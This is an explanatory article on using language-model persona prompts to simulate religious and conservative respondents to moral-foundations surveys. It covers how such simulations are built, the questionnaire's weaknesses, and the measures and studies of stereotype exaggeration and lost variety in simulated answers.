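# Persona prompting to simulate religious and conservative respondents with language models

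## Silicon sampling and the moral judgments it tries to reproduce

In silicon sampling, researchers have a language model answer survey questions in the role of people they describe to it, and use its answers in place of those from a human sample. Political scientists, psychologists and market researchers have tried it. The people they simulate include religious believers and political conservatives, who on average give more moral weight than others do to purity (bodily and spiritual cleanliness, chastity, sacredness) and to authority (respect for tradition, rank and legitimate leaders). A model told to answer as such a person may give the judgments that such people really give, or a cruder version of them. To tell which, one needs to know something about how researchers run the simulations and about the human surveys they check them against.

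### Making a silicon sample

A researcher begins by choosing respondents, ideally from a real survey, so that the simulated crowd has the same mix of ages, faiths and party loyalties as the human one. For each respondent the researcher writes a persona prompt, the instruction that tells the model whom to answer as. If it names only a group, such as "conservative" or "Catholic", it is a label persona. If it describes a life or a survey profile, it is a biography persona. The survey item comes next, along with the permitted answers. A short prompt of the biographical kind could read:

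> I am 61 years old and I live in Tennessee. I go to a Baptist church every Sunday. In politics I call myself conservative. Asked how far I agree that chastity is an important virtue, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), I answer:

The model continues the text, in this case with a number. Language models choose each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the researcher either runs the prompt many times or, where the software allows it, reads the probabilities directly. Doing this for every persona and every item produces a table of answers in the same form as the human survey, which the researcher then compares with the human answers. Many researchers also collect the model's default answers, given without a persona, to see how much the persona changes them.

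In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues named silicon sampling and made the original case for it. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had picked up many slants from its training text, each tied to a kind of person, and that a suitable prompt would bring out the matching one. This differs from the usual description of a language model's bias as a single slant in everything it writes. The paper coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in a human subgroup. Argyle and colleagues made their claim about groups and did not expect a simulated respondent to match its human counterpart answer for answer.

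They also addressed the worry that the internet over-represents some people and under-represents others. A researcher can prompt the model with different types of people in the proportions that a national survey found. This corrects for the skew in the training text, but only if the model answers correctly for each type.

Their best-known test used participants in the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For each participant, they wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including church attendance, ideology and party, and recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to a vote for the Republican candidate. Simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. Over the same years, the correlations were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.94 among churchgoers, and 0.84, 0.88 and 0.91 among conservatives. Among independents who leaned to neither party,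 the correlation in 2020 was 0.02.

These numbers are impressive, but votes are relatively easy to predict. The backstory already contained the person's party and ideology, either of which was enough for GPT-3 to predict most votes, and the match nearly vanished for people without a party. Party membership is a less direct guide to whether someone thinks a disgusting but harmless act is wrong. Argyle and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which GPT-3 received eleven of a person's survey answers and had to supply the twelfth, and the associations between answers were close to the human ones on average. However, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined that test and found that the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of associations ranged from .23 to .84, depending on the set-up. In a companion study with two psychological scales,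 no single combination of model, prompt format and demographic detail was best on every measure, and a set-up that ranked people correctly could still get the spread of answers wrong.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT 5.4, in a faster and a slower mode and found that both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found that simulations matched human responses faithfully, while others found that they distorted groups. It also describes a success in market research, where simulated ratings of personal-care products reproduced human rankings at about 90 percent of the consistency that people show when they answer the same survey twice.

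Researchers persist partly because of cost. The GPT-3 side of one of the three studies in *Out of One, Many* cost $29, and Argyle and colleagues proposed using such samples to try out question wordings and find relationships worth testing before paying human participants. A model would also be useful if it could stand in for groups that polls barely reach. A denomination that makes up 2 percent of a country supplies about twenty people to a national poll of a thousand, which is too few to say much about the denomination and far too few to say anything about its liberal or its elderly members.

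### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

Most research on how religious and conservative people judge moral questions uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They looked for virtues that appear in many cultures and have a plausible evolutionary origin, and settled on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (which some papers call sanctity). Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three tie people into groups, roles and duties, so psychologists call them the binding foundations. The theory was partly a criticism of earlier moral psychology, which had studied only harm, rights and justice. That work hardly counted rules about food, sex or prayer as moral, so it left out much of what conservatives and religious people care about.

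The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain*. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In the first of its two parts, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as the authority item "Whether or not someone conformed to the traditions of society". In the second part, they agree or disagree with statements, such as the purity item "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Both parts use a six-point scale, and a person's score on each foundation is the average of the six answers. A couple of unscored items catch careless respondents, for instance by asking whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong.

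Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, had already tested earlier versions of these items on several thousand volunteers. They predicted that liberals would base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives would draw on all five foundations more evenly. In the first study, 1,613 adults rated the relevance items. Those who placed themselves further right rated loyalty, authority and purity higher, and care and fairness lower. The pattern held in the United States, in Britain and in a mixed group of other countries.

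Liberals did not, on average, call purity or authority irrelevant, and people across the spectrum rated care and fairness highly. The size of the gap between liberals and conservatives also depends on the kind of question. In the second study, with 2,212 participants, people who were one standard deviation more conservative rated the relevance of authority .39 standard deviations higher on average, and that of purity .38 higher. For agreement with concrete statements, the differences were .62 and .57. A test of whether a model exaggerates the gap therefore has to compare simulated and human answers to the same kind of question, since a simulated difference that looks too large beside the relevance items may look about right beside the agreement items.

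The other two studies used measures other than rating scales. In one, 8,193 people said how much money they would want for acts such as selling their soul on paper or cursing their parents to their face. Conservatives wanted more money than liberals to violate each of the three binding foundations. The other study counted words in sermons. Purity words made up 0.64 percent of the text in Southern Baptist sermons and 0.25 percent in Unitarian ones, while authority words made up 0.98 percent and 0.46 percent. Raters who read the passages in context found that the Unitarian preachers often mentioned authority to reject it.

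The volunteers selected themselves through websites, and few were conservative. The first study had 264 conservatives and 902 liberals. Graham and colleagues cited an early report from a nationally representative American survey that showed the same pattern, so the direction of the difference is fairly reliable, but the exact averages are less so. People are also poor judges of these averages. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found that people hold an exaggerated picture of the typical conservative.

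### Religious people and conservative people

Religious believers also tend to give more weight to the binding foundations. Ståhl (2021), in *The amoral atheist?*, compared believers and disbelievers in the United States and Sweden, with 429 participants in two smaller studies and 4,193 in two larger ones. Disbelievers gave less weight to the binding foundations in both countries, while the two groups differed only slightly on care and fairness. Sweden is among the most secular countries in the world, so the link between religion and party politics in the United States cannot fully explain the difference. Ståhl also cites earlier evidence that religious commitment predicts all three binding foundations after researchers control for political orientation.

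In the study of taboo acts, Graham and colleagues controlled for religious attendance as well as age, gender and education. Conservatism still predicted reluctance to violate loyalty (.42) and authority (.31), but its link with purity was weak (.11). This suggests that much of conservatives' apparent concern with purity reflects churchgoing, while their concern with authority is more closely tied to their politics.

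Religious people and conservatives are overlapping groups, but exceptions are not rare. A Unitarian minister is religious and liberal. A secular conservative may care a lot about rank and tradition and have no view on chastity. Libertarians often vote with the right, yet the 1,034 libertarians in the study of taboo acts were the least reluctant of all to violate any of the five foundations for money. *Moral Foundations and Voting Intention in Italy* (Milesi, 2017) describes research that split liberals and conservatives into six subtypes. Social conservatives, who are moderate on economic questions and very conservative on social ones, cared more about purity than people who are conservative on both. Some liberals with mixed views also scored higher on purity than consistent liberals did. The word "conservative" in a persona prompt covers all the conservative types.

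Believers also differ from one another. Bulbulia, Osborne and Sibley (2013), in *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand*, surveyed 1,512 religious New Zealanders, 86 percent of them Christian, and asked what their religion was for. Some people value faith as an end in itself, which psychologists call intrinsic religiosity. Concern for purity was very closely associated with this orientation (a standardised coefficient of .86), but the coefficient for authority was negative (−.50). Among believers with the same concern for purity, those who deferred more to authority were less intrinsically religious. Bulbulia and colleagues had predicted this because the authority items concern worldly authority, and trust in worldly authority can conflict with trust in religious authority. Believers who treat faith as an open-ended search also scored lower on authority, and higher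 on fairness. The sample comes from one fairly secular country, and the pattern may not hold in more religious places such as Alabama or Lagos. But if it holds even roughly, a model that raises both purity and authority whenever the prompt contains the word "religious" will misrepresent many believers.

Part of the link between purity and religion comes from the questionnaire. One of the six purity items asks how relevant it is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of, and another calls chastity an important and valuable virtue. A devout person can endorse both without being especially sensitive to disgust or contamination, so the purity scale partly measures religiosity. This makes the scale a somewhat too easy test for a simulation, since a persona prompt that says "Catholic" nearly gives away the answer to the item about God.

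### How good a yardstick is the MFQ?

A comparison between simulated and real scores can be no better than the real scores, and the MFQ has many critics. Their oldest complaint is about reliability. Psychologists commonly measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which ordinarily runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely the items of a scale vary together; .70 is a common target. In the 2009 studies, alpha was .39 for the relevance of authority in the first study and .24 for the loyalty statements in the second, though both scales were shorter than those in the finished MFQ. Among the Italian students in Milesi's first study, the full questionnaire reached .74 for purity but only .59 for authority. Milesi's defence is that the items are meant to cover the whole breadth of a foundation, so they should not repeat one another. One of the questionnaire's developers, writing on the website of The Righteous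 Mind, adds that very short versions are much worse and that 20 items is the fewest he and his colleagues will endorse. The defence is reasonable as far as it goes, but real people still answer the authority items rather unevenly, so a simulated person who answers all six in the same way differs from them.

A second criticism is that people's answers do not fit neatly into five foundations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, list earlier attempts to fit the five-foundation model. In a sample of 26,014 Americans, it scored .824 on a common index of fit, where .95 counts as good. Their own model, built and replicated on 11,496 people in total, fits well but needs seven foundations and separates purity from sanctity. This matters for religious respondents because a single purity score may be averaging two concerns. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in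 *Measuring Morality*, found with 464,229 respondents that the fit improves greatly once the analysis allows for the difference between relevance items and agreement items. On their account, much of the poor fit comes from the questionnaire's format and does not refute the theory.

The MFQ is harder to use across cultures and ethnic groups. Zakharin and Bates review a test in 27 countries that found little support for the five-part structure. They also review a comparison of Black and White Americans in which the MFQ failed a basic condition for comparing averages, that people with the same underlying concern should get the same score regardless of group. A meta-analysis they cite found a correlation close to zero between moral foundations and political orientation in Black samples. The familiar moral profile of conservatives therefore mostly describes White conservatives. A model that applies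 it to a Black Baptist who calls herself conservative would be wrong even if it had learned the published averages perfectly.

It is also unclear what the authority and loyalty items measure. When people read "authority" they tend to think of police officers and generals, and conservatives may like those authorities better. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested this by rewriting the items to refer to liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. Liberals and conservatives both endorsed moral values more when the items referred to their own side. With the neutral middle-class target, conservatives still scored higher than liberals on the binding foundations, so partisanship does not fully explain the difference. They also point to a rival instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describes specific misdeeds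 and avoids political content. Political identity is less closely related to people's answers on the vignettes, except on purity.

The developers have responded to the problems across cultures mainly with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which Mohammad Atari and colleagues published in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). It has 36 items on a five-point scale and splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit). According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, the team tested it on 3,902 people in 19 nations, and reliability ranged from .73 to .95, a clear improvement. Of the foundations, purity varied most with culture. Checks in particular countries are still under way. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) registers a plan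 to examine a German version, including its links with religiosity and ideology, on about 1,200 people. Scores from the two questionnaires are not interchangeable, so a simulation has to use the same version as the human survey it is compared with.

Despite its faults, the MFQ gives researchers a definite standard for checking whether a silicon sample of religious or conservative people reproduces both the group averages and the variety within the group. If simulated conservatives differ more from simulated liberals on purity than real conservatives do from real liberals, the model has the direction of the difference right but exaggerates its size. A model could also match the conservative average exactly while giving every simulated conservative nearly the same answer, a fault known as flattening, which leaves both libertarians and social conservatives out of the sample.

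## How exaggeration and lost variety are measured

In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 American volunteers answer the MFQ as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. The last two instructions are much like the persona prompts later given to language models. The answers show how people exaggerate when they play these roles, and economists later used the data to test a formula for exaggeration that also works for models.

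### People answering as a typical conservative

The volunteers came through Project Implicit, a research website. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. Each of the two parts of the MFQ came in three versions (oneself, typical liberal, typical conservative), and every participant received four of the six resulting questionnaires at random. The instruction for the liberal and conservative versions was to "answer all questions as a typical conservative" or liberal, which is nearly the same wording as a label persona.

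Participants got the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives right on all five foundations, but they greatly overstated its size. Graham and colleagues found an average absolute gap of 1.41 points on the six-point scale between the imagined typical liberal and the imagined typical conservative, compared with 0.57 between real liberals and real conservatives. Even participants at the two extremes of the political scale differed by only 0.98 on average.

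Conservatives who visit a psychology website may be unusually mild, so Graham and colleagues also compared the imagined answers with a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,001 people, using the items that both surveys contained. They still found exaggeration. The word "typical" is a harder problem, because some participants may have taken it to mean an exemplary party member rather than an average one. A persona prompt that says only "you are a conservative" has the same ambiguity.

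On the relevance items, participants underestimated how relevant conservatives find care by 0.97 points, a larger error than their overestimates for authority (0.53) and purity (0.36). On the agreement items, the error was larger for purity (0.70) than for care (0.26). A study that checks a model only on the binding foundations, which include authority and purity, could therefore miss a good part of the caricature.

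Liberals were the least accurate about both sides. They overestimated conservatives' concern for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for conservatives themselves and 0.28 for moderates. They also underestimated other liberals' concern for these foundations. On the relevance of purity, however, conservatives imagined a wider gap between the two sides (1.53 points) than liberals did (1.39), mainly because they underestimated how much liberals care about purity.

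Everyone, including the people being stereotyped, shared roughly the same stereotype. This matters for silicon sampling because a language model learns both from what conservatives write and from what others write about them, so it could pick up the stereotype as easily as the views of the group itself. A model that answered exactly as these participants did would closely match how Americans imagine conservatives but be a poor simulation of actual conservatives.

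### A formula for exaggeration

In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation for why the errors run in this direction. When people think about a group, they most easily recall the types of members that are more common in that group than in some other group. They then give those members too much weight, which exaggerates a real difference between the groups. Many Americans picture Floridians as elderly because Florida has a larger share of people over 65 than the rest of the country, although only about 17 percent of Floridians are that old.

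For averages, this leads to a simple formula:

> imagined mean = (1 + γ) × real mean of the group − γ × real mean of the contrast group

The number γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration. At zero, the imagined mean equals the real one. At 1, the imagined group lies twice as far from the contrast group's real mean as the real group does. A negative γ means that people understate the difference. To find γ from data, one divides the error by the real gap:

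> γ = (imagined mean − real mean) ÷ (real mean − contrast group's real mean)

On the relevance of purity, the real conservatives in the 2012 study averaged 3.02, the real liberals 2.33 and the imagined conservative 3.38. The error is 0.36 and the real gap is 0.69, so γ is about 0.52. On the relevance of authority, the averages were 2.88, 2.44 and 3.41, in the same order. The error is 0.53 and the real gap is 0.44, so γ is about 1.2. By this measure, people exaggerated conservatives' concern for authority more than twice as much as their concern for purity.

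That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because γ grows quickly when the real gap is small. For the agreement items on authority, participants overshot by nearly the same amount (0.50 points), but the real gap was 1.19, so γ falls to 0.42. For the relevance of loyalty, where real liberals and conservatives differ by only 0.12, γ is above 3. Comparing γ across foundations therefore also requires looking at the error in scale points.

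The formula can also give a different γ for each group. If γ were the same for both, the imagined gap would be 1 + 2γ times the real one. For the relevance of authority, that would make the imagined gap about 3.4 times the real one, but it was only about 2.4 times as wide because participants placed the typical liberal almost correctly.

Bordalo and colleagues derived the formula as an approximation for groups that are nearly alike. They tested it on 45 items from the 2012 data and on 66 results from the American National Election Studies. The imagined gap was wider than the real one in 109 of the 111 cases. In the 2012 data, people's estimate of the conservative mean rose by 1.02 points for each point in the real conservative mean, and fell by 0.35 for each point in the real liberal mean. If people were simply estimating what conservatives think, the liberal mean should make no difference.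 The two numbers do not fit the formula exactly, since a γ of 0.35 would require the first to be 1.35. This means γ is better read as a summary of exaggeration than as a law.

The choice of contrast group matters too. In a laboratory experiment with 301 participants, Bordalo and colleagues showed a group of cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, beside a group of boys. When the boys also wore purple and green, 35 percent of participants wrongly said that green was the more common colour among the girls. When the boys wore purple and blue, so that only girls wore green, 46 percent made this mistake, although the girls' shirts were the same. For "conservative" the obvious contrast is "liberal", but for "Catholic" it could be Protestants, atheists or the whole population, and γ will differ with each.

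Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the formula to language models and found mostly positive values of γ. They point out that a positive γ raises a group's imagined mean only where the group really scores higher than its contrast group. Conservatives score lower than liberals on care, so a positive γ lowers their imagined mean. The 2012 relevance scores for care (3.43 for real conservatives, 4.00 for liberals, 2.46 for the imagined conservative) give a γ of 1.7.

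### Gaps, spreads and η²

Because γ uses only averages, it cannot detect flattening: a completely uniform group with the right average has a γ of zero.

A popular measure that does take variety into account is eta squared (η²), the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains. It runs from 0, where knowing the group tells one nothing about the answer, to 1, where the group settles it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculate η² for real people and for a model's simulated people, and call the difference a stereotyping index. For two groups of equal size the calculation is short:

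> η² = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [(gap ÷ 2)² + average variance within the groups]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far members typically lie from their group's average. In the 2012 study, the standard deviation for the relevance of purity was 0.95 among conservatives and 0.97 among liberals. With the real gap of 0.69, η² is about 0.11, so politics explains only about a ninth of the variation between these people, even for purity. The table shows what happens when a simulation gets the gap, the spread or both wrong. The wider gap of 1.32 is the one participants imagined.

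| Simulation | Gap between groups | Standard deviation within groups | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real answers | 0.69 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Flattened only | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Exaggerated only | 1.32 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Flattened and exaggerated | 1.32 | 0.3 | 0.83 |

A high η² alone is therefore not enough to tell flattening from exaggeration. The 0.57 in the second row comes from a simulation with perfectly accurate averages. A simulation with realistic variety would reach the same figure if the gap between its group averages were about 2.2 points, more than three times the real gap.

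Researchers use "flattening" to mean different things. Chen and colleagues conclude from high η² values that models stereotype groups and do not flatten them, by which they mean erasing the differences between groups. A high η² is evidence against that kind of flattening, but it doesn't rule out too little variety within each group, which others call flattening and which may be what raised η².

Measuring the gap between groups directly helps, but some measures are also affected by lost variety. Chen and colleagues also compare the percentage of each group that answers at the high end of the scale. A loss of variety can widen the gap between these percentages without changing the gap between the group averages. Suppose each group's purity scores follow a bell curve, and we count the people who score above the midpoint between the two averages. With the real spreads, about 64 percent of conservatives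 and 36 percent of liberals score above it, a gap of 28 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the figures are about 87 and 13 percent, and the gap is 75 points.

It is best to report the gap between groups and the spread within them separately, as Bang, Kim and Min (2026) do for American political surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They divide the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans by the human gap, and the simulated spread within parties by the human spread. On one survey, simulated respondents from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, had a party gap 1.84 times the human one but kept 91 percent of the human spread, so the main fault was exaggeration. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which they queried in October 2026, had a gap 2.23 times the human one and only 41 percent of the spread, so it both exaggerated the gap and lost variety.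 The share of variation that party explained was several times too high for both models, so it could not have distinguished these two cases.

η² divides by the total variation in a model's own answers, so a model can score higher because its answers vary less. *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and measured how much of the variation in 15 attitudes their profiles predicted. As a share of each model's own variation, the figure was 0.731 for GPT-5-mini and 0.695 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 0.192 for the real people. Dividing by the human variation instead reversed the models' order, giving 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.617 for Gemini. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5-mini's answers had roughly 64 percent of the human variance and Gemini's roughly 89 percent, so GPT-5-mini looked more stereotyped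 on its own scale partly because its answers varied less.

Group size also affects η². In the worked example, half the sample is conservative. If the group made up only 5 percent, the same gap and spreads would give an η² of about 0.02. Small denominations therefore tend to have low values even if their members differ a lot from everyone else. A simulated sample also needs the same mix of groups as the human sample for their η² values to be comparable.

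### Two measures for whole sets of answers

η² treats answers as numbers, which makes little sense for an item such as "Which of these is the most serious sin?" Cramér's V avoids this. It starts from a table that counts how many members of each group chose each answer, and measures how far those counts are from what one would see if group and answer were unrelated. The result runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the strongest possible relation). If 70 of 100 churchgoers and 30 of 100 other people agree that chastity is a virtue, V is 0.40. If a model makes the numbers 90 and 10, V is 0.80. The corresponding η² values, with agreement coded as 1 and disagreement as 0, are 0.16 and 0.64, so researchers should not compare a V from one study with an η² from another.

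V ignores the order of the answers, so a change from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts the same as a change to "strongly disagree". It also has the same ambiguity as η². No measure can fully separate exaggeration from lost variety on a yes-or-no item, because when agreement among churchgoers rises from 70 to 90 percent, the group becomes both more extreme and more uniform. Scales with several answers are better for separating the two.

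The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the simulated distribution of answers is from the real one. To calculate it, researchers list the percentage of real people and of simulated people who chose each answer, average the two lists, and measure how far each list is from that average. In its usual form, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

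Suppose an item has four possible answers, and real conservatives choose them in the proportions 25, 50, 25 and 0 percent. One model puts every simulated conservative on the second answer, which matches the real average but removes all the variety. Another moves everyone up by one answer, giving 0, 25, 50 and 25 percent, which keeps the variety but makes the average too high. The divergence is 0.31 in both cases, so it indicates roughly how inaccurate a simulation is, but not whether the average or the variety is wrong.

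Divergence can miss a fault completely if researchers calculate it only for the whole population. A model might overstate conservatives' concern about purity and understate liberals', and the two errors could cancel in the overall percentages. So a low divergence is reassuring about a group only if researchers calculated it for that group.

### Three kinds of spread

All these measures require an estimate of how much simulated members of a group differ from one another, but studies do not always estimate the same kind of variation. Answers can vary between different personas, such as a Baptist retiree in Tennessee and a libertarian engineer in Nevada, or by chance between repeated runs of one persona. A simulation should reproduce the variation between real people in the group.

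*Beyond Proxy Metrics (2026)* compares human participants with models using a standard statistical result that divides the variance of human answers into two parts. The first is the average variance within individuals, who may answer differently on another day, and the second is the variance from lasting differences between individuals. Running one prompt many times produces only the first kind. Even if the total variance matched that of the human sample, this would not show that the model had reproduced the differences between people.

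The confusion does the most harm with label personas. If a researcher prompts a model a thousand times with "You are a conservative", there is only one persona, so there is no spread between personas. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models (2026)*, a study of how people and a model interpret small words in sentences, describes variation among answers to the same prompt as noise around a single fixed judgment. The study tried to increase this noise by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The answers hardly changed across temperatures from 0 to 2 because the model put nearly all its probability on one response.

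The amount of noise varies widely between models. *CogGym (2026)*, which compares human and machine judgments on a large set of tasks, found that repeated runs at a temperature of 1 produced 72 percent of the human variability for GPT-5.2, 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 percent for Gemma 4 and 10 percent for Claude Opus. GPT-5.2 may just be less consistent from run to run, so its higher figure doesn't show that it represents a wider range of people.

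The spread of answers in the 2012 experiment can be misread in a similar way. When participants answered as a typical conservative, the standard deviation for the relevance of purity was 0.97, almost the same as among real conservatives. This measures how much roughly 1,500 people (about two thirds of the participants) disagreed about one imaginary person. They were not asked how much variety they thought existed among conservatives. Bordalo and colleagues note that, under some versions of their theory, a stereotype also reduces the variety that people see in a group. If so, exaggeration and flattening could have the same cause.

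Biography personas add real differences between prompts, but each answer still contains noise. *Calibrating the Instrument (2026)* separated the two by giving the same message to three fixed personas, 20 times each. The standard deviation was about 0.77 between runs of one persona and about 1.3 to 1.4 across a varied population of personas. After squaring, roughly a third of the variance that looked like differences between simulated people came from the model's inconsistency. In *Stable Personas (2026)*, by contrast, the assigned persona accounted for 92 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores and repeated runs for only about 7 percent. A large share was to be expected because the personas were designed to have different levels of ADHD symptoms. Judging whether 92 percent is good or bad would require a human figure for comparison.

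Running each biography many times does not create more respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* simulated each of 2,012 Singaporean survey participants 30 times in each of its two modes, which produced 60,360 response sets per mode but still represented only 2,012 different people. Two Catholic women of the same age, education and politics can disagree about many things, and rerunning the prompt recovers little of that disagreement. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, repeated runs produced only 12 percent of the variation that remains among real people after accounting for their profiles.

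Bang and colleagues propose asking each simulated person the same questions twice, a check that survey researchers have long used on humans. The correlation between the two sets of answers, called test-retest reliability, is high when differences between people are stable and low when they are mostly noise. In a survey that asked people the same questions ten days apart, 8.1 percent of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. For Qwen3.8-27B, with the common methods of adding variety, the figure was between 14.9 and 18.1 percent. The simulated people differed from one another at any given moment, but their own answers also changed considerably when the questions were repeated.

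## Moral questionnaires answered under a political label

The simplest way to simulate a conservative is to put "You are politically conservative" in front of each item of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and record the answer. A label persona like this contains nothing else about the respondent, so the answers show what the model associates with the word. Researchers have run this test or a close variant since 2023, mostly on models released between 2020 and 2024. Some report that the simulated conservatives match real ones poorly, and others that they are exaggerated. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measured error.

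### Early tests on GPT-3

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ to four versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each item 50 times, always in a fresh prompt, and kept the most common answer. They then repeated the questionnaire with a sentence telling the model it was politically liberal, moderate or conservative. Their detailed results are for DaVinci2, the GPT-3 version whose default answers they judged most human-like.

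For comparison they used 1,613 internet volunteers from the 2009 study of liberals and conservatives, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Korean students. They measured the distance between GPT-3 and each human group by adding up the absolute differences on the five foundations, each of which runs from 0 to 5. These are the distances to the volunteers:

| Persona given to GPT-3 | Human liberals | Human moderates | Human conservatives |
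|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

With the conservative persona, GPT-3 was closer to human conservatives than to liberals or moderates, and this was also true in the American and Korean samples. But it was even closer to conservatives with no persona. Adding the label doubled its distance from conservatives, to about half a point per foundation, and also took it two points further from liberals. The default answers were already near those of real conservatives, and the label seems to have pushed them too far in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that the conservative persona gave fairness much less weight than real conservatives do, and suspected that GPT-3 had learned "a sort of caricature" from its training text.

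The liberal persona had the opposite problem. It brought GPT-3 closer to human liberals, but the answers were still nearer to those of moderates.

The volunteers' scores are not fully comparable with GPT-3's. In the 2009 study the volunteers rated only relevance items, whereas GPT-3's scores combine relevance and agreement items, and the gap between liberals and conservatives differs between the two types of item. The overshoot is smaller against the American sample, which completed the questionnaire. GPT-3's distance from American conservatives was 2.57 without a persona and 2.90 with the conservative one.

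The caricature also appeared outside the questionnaire, when Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-3 talk to a fundraiser for Save the Children and decide how much to give. It gave $93 on average without a persona and $96 as a liberal. As a conservative it gave only $24 on average, because it refused to give anything in seven runs out of ten. A meta-analysis they cite found that American conservatives give more than liberals. Prompts expressing values that conservatives tend to hold did not lower the donations. GPT-3 gave $98 after "You believe in traditional roles" and $145 after a sentence about sacrificing oneself for one's country. So GPT-3 had associations with the word "conservative" that it did not have with these values.

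Another result casts doubt on whether the purity score measured purity. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for the sentence that would raise each foundation's score most relative to the others. The sentences they tried for purity included "You are religious" and "You believe in purity", but the most effective was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which is about rank and seems to belong with authority.

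### A label the model chose itself

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, repeated 14 psychology studies about 1,000 times each on text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 often called GPT-3.5. One was the survey on liberals and conservatives, which asks for the respondent's politics before the 15 relevance items, so the model gave its own political label.

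The model chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6 percent of 1,030 runs and the moderate answer in the other four. When Park and colleagues listed the same options in reverse, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3 percent of runs. In both cases it nearly always picked the last option, so its stated politics depended almost entirely on the order of the options.

Park and colleagues compared the resulting moral ratings with those of 21,933 human liberals and 4,128 human conservatives. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

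| Foundation | GPT-3.5, "liberal" runs | GPT-3.5, "conservative" runs | Human liberals | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.02 (0.43) | 3.84 (0.48) | 3.93 (0.76) | 3.48 (0.89) |
| Fairness | 4.33 (0.26) | 4.26 (0.25) | 4.04 (0.67) | 3.44 (0.87) |
| Loyalty | 2.10 (0.88) | 2.24 (0.77) | 2.06 (0.94) | 3.03 (1.02) |
| Authority | 3.36 (0.61) | 3.34 (0.47) | 1.88 (0.86) | 2.81 (0.91) |
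| Purity | 2.88 (1.08) | 3.07 (0.94) | 1.44 (0.94) | 2.88 (1.11) |

The political label made very little difference to GPT-3.5's answers. Human conservatives rate purity 1.44 points higher than human liberals do, while the "conservative" and "liberal" GPT-3.5 runs differ by 0.19. On authority, the human gap is 0.93 and the GPT-3.5 gap is practically zero. Even the "liberal" runs rated authority higher than human conservatives do.

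Park and colleagues describe both sets of runs as having right-leaning foundations because, by their simplest distance measure, both were closest to human conservatives. By two other measures, the "liberal" runs were closest to moderates. The term "right-leaning" fits only loosely, since authority and purity were high but loyalty was at the liberal level and fairness was above the average of either human group.

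A respondent can also end up close to conservatives by accident, because conservatives rate the five foundations fairly evenly and anyone who gives every item a similar rating will resemble them. A respondent who answered 3 to all 15 items would be only 1.26 from the human conservatives in the table, compared with 5.59 from the liberals. GPT-3.5's "conservative" runs were farther from the conservatives than that, at 2.70. The same objection applies to Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 leans conservative by default, since the profile they describe also weighted the foundations fairly evenly.

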